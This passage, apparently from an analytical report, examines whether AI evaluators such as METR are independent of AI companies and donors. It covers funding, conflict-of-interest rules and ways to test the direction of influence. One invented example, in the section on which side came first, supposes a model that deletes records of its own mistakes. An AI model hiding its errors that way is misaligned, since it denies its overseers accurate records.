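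That reason could be sincere, and METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against relying on such trust in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for anyone to base safety standards on opaque judgement.

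### Checking the map of ties

Bak-Coleman's map, published on 28 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to trace these relationships. It covers AI companies, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for independent evaluation. In Bak-Coleman's summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluation groups, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map and invited corrections, so its main links are worth checking against the organisations' own documents.

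Public sources support several of these connections. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, confirms on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Guidelight's biography of Hedley lists jobs at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. METR names Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. METR's staff list also includes Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025 after complaining that his team was becoming an advocacy arm.

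Company funding is less direct than the map's summary might suggest. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text in which companies sell access to their models. Gyges objects that these tokens would cost METR millions of dollars if it had to buy them. METR's named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and the Astralis Foundation, which avoids company money.

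The ties can also bias people in different directions. Cunningham's old job might make him lenient towards OpenAI, but someone who left in frustration might also be harsher than a stranger. Bak-Coleman (2026) gives another example in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. In November OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, it might benefit from a damaging report on OpenAI. Counting these ties measures how closely the organisations are connected, but not which of them the ties favour.

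The count can also make a group look less independent because it disclosed more. Much of the evidence against METR comes from METR's own disclosures, while *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most AI evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

### METR's policy and the evaluators' replies

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Staff must judge each conflict by how it would affect a reasonable outsider's trust. METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

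People involved in the Forum responded to the map by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. METR staff helped write the standard, which is about 19 pages long. Bak-Coleman's main objection is that its checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It therefore misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

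One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still correctly "no", and the standard included no question about job talks. METR disclosed the talks anyway in its own report, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. The disclosure let readers discount the evaluator's judgement, but the evaluator still had a reason to please a possible employer.

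The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, asks for more than AEF-1 covers. It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on findings. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for limits on what companies can redact. Evaluators evidently recognise that fear of losing future work could influence them.

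Evaluators disagree about whether to charge the AI companies whose models they assess. METR takes no fee, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on results, accepts no other grants or investment from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings.

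A company has some leverage over an outside evaluator whether or not it pays them, because it can withhold the next contract from a paid evaluator and access from an unpaid one. Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the companies would pay into, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum. Such a fund would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but it would give less protection to an evaluator whose findings all the companies disliked.

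### Donors as a separate influence

A large donor can redirect a field without a company's involvement. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave about 1.6 times what Manifund expects the second-largest donor, the OpenAI Foundation, to give in 2026. Researchers who need money have good reason to propose work that Coefficient likes.

If Coefficient chooses projects purely on its own view of what matters, its influence is not agenda capture, because industry is not driving those choices. Some critics still object to donor influence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long prioritised AI risk. A donor with those beliefs might favour evaluators who are too hard on AI companies as easily as ones who are too soft.

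The donor and company explanations overlap because some donors own part of the industry. Gyges reports that Coefficient's main backers are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges also reports that METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Neither RAND nor Coefficient appears on METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete.

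Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Moving a stake prevents the donor from profiting personally, but the charity still has more to give away when the company does well. The people it funds are still exposed to the company's share price.

That exposure may soon grow. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Founders and employees could turn more of their shares into cash to donate through a $6 billion tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders, and through the company's planned stock market listing. METR's rule bars direct gifts from employees, but an employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers later chose METR. A conflict policy needs to specify whether that counts as a gift from an employee.

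A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the share price might matter:

loss of budget = share of budget from donors who hold company stock × fall in the stock's value

Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $10 million, 40% of it from donors whose wealth is in Anthropic stock, and those donors cut their gifts in proportion to any fall in the share price. A critical report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $40,000, a small incentive compared with the risk of losing access. A successful campaign to stop Anthropic from training more capable models might halve the company's value, which would cost the nonprofit $2 million. Funding from such donors is therefore most likely to discourage work on whether the company should continue at all.

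An investigator could separate donors' beliefs from their financial interests by comparing how their grantees rate different companies. A donor who sincerely favours careful AI development has no reason to want Anthropic judged more gently than an equally careful competitor. If groups that depend on donors with a stake in Anthropic rated its safeguards higher than OpenAI's, while other evaluators with the same evidence rated the two equally, the donors' stake would be a more likely explanation than their beliefs. The investigator would also have to check that these groups hadn't received better access to Anthropic.

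### Which side came first

If companies lead the field, topics should appear in company papers before independent ones. An investigator could choose a threshold, such as 2% of a group's safety papers, and record when each group first reached it:

company lead = date independent work reached the threshold − date company work reached it

A positive lead on most topics would fit the idea that independent researchers follow the companies, and a negative lead would fit the reverse.

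A common cause can easily produce the same result. Suppose a company notices in January that a model it is training sometimes deletes records of its own mistakes. It publishes a paper about this in May and releases the model in June. Outside researchers notice the same behaviour and publish in October, five months after the company. They would have written the same paper if the company had published nothing, because both groups were responding to the model. If this happened with ten topics, the company would come first every time. The chance of that happening by luck is about one in 1,000, so a larger sample would make the wrong conclusion, that the company influenced the outside researchers, look more certain.

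Restricting the test to models that everyone could study from the same day would remove this head start. The investigator could also compare how quickly similar outsiders with and without company ties take up a topic after a company publishes a paper on it. If the paper matters only because it contains a good idea, both groups should respond at about the same speed.

The result also depends on how broadly the investigator defines a topic. The Forum's September letter on embedded evaluators came after the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, had publicly called for such evaluators, so the companies appear to have led on that narrow topic. But on the broader topic of independent evaluation, the Forum had published AEF-1 the previous December, about nine months before Amodei's call.

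### What happens when money or access changes

Outside shocks are better evidence of the direction of influence than publication dates. A shock is useful if it changes researchers' funding or access for reasons unrelated to their findings. An investigator can then compare the researchers' topics before and after the shock, as with risk estimates.

Suppose a company runs short of computing power and stops giving a group of academics free use of its released models. In this invented example, the figures are the share of each group's papers on topics the company favours:

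| | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics who lost free use | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Similar academics who never had it | 50% | 48% | −2 |

The difference between the changes is 13 percentage points. If the changes in individual academics' shares had a standard deviation of 20 points, an investigator would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

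Tracking what the academics worked on after losing free use of models would help to separate adaptation from selection. If they moved to other topics, the free use had influenced their choice of topic, but if they kept to the same topics and published less, it had supported work they had already chosen to do. The test works less well for access to unreleased models, because some experiments are impossible without it, whatever the researcher would prefer to study.

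The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. It owned a large stake in Anthropic, and a charitable fund financed by its founders had been paying for AI safety research. The fund's grantees lost expected money for reasons unrelated to their work. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which changed what the whole field worked on. Comparing the grantees' work before and after the collapse would therefore be misleading without a similar group whose donors remained solvent.

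Anthropic's listing could provide a funding shock in the other direction, by bringing new money to some safety groups and not others. To study its effects, an investigator would have to record each group's research topics, conclusions and views of the companies before the donations arrived. They would also have to allow for donors choosing groups that already agreed with them, perhaps by comparing groups that narrowly won grants with groups that narrowly missed out.
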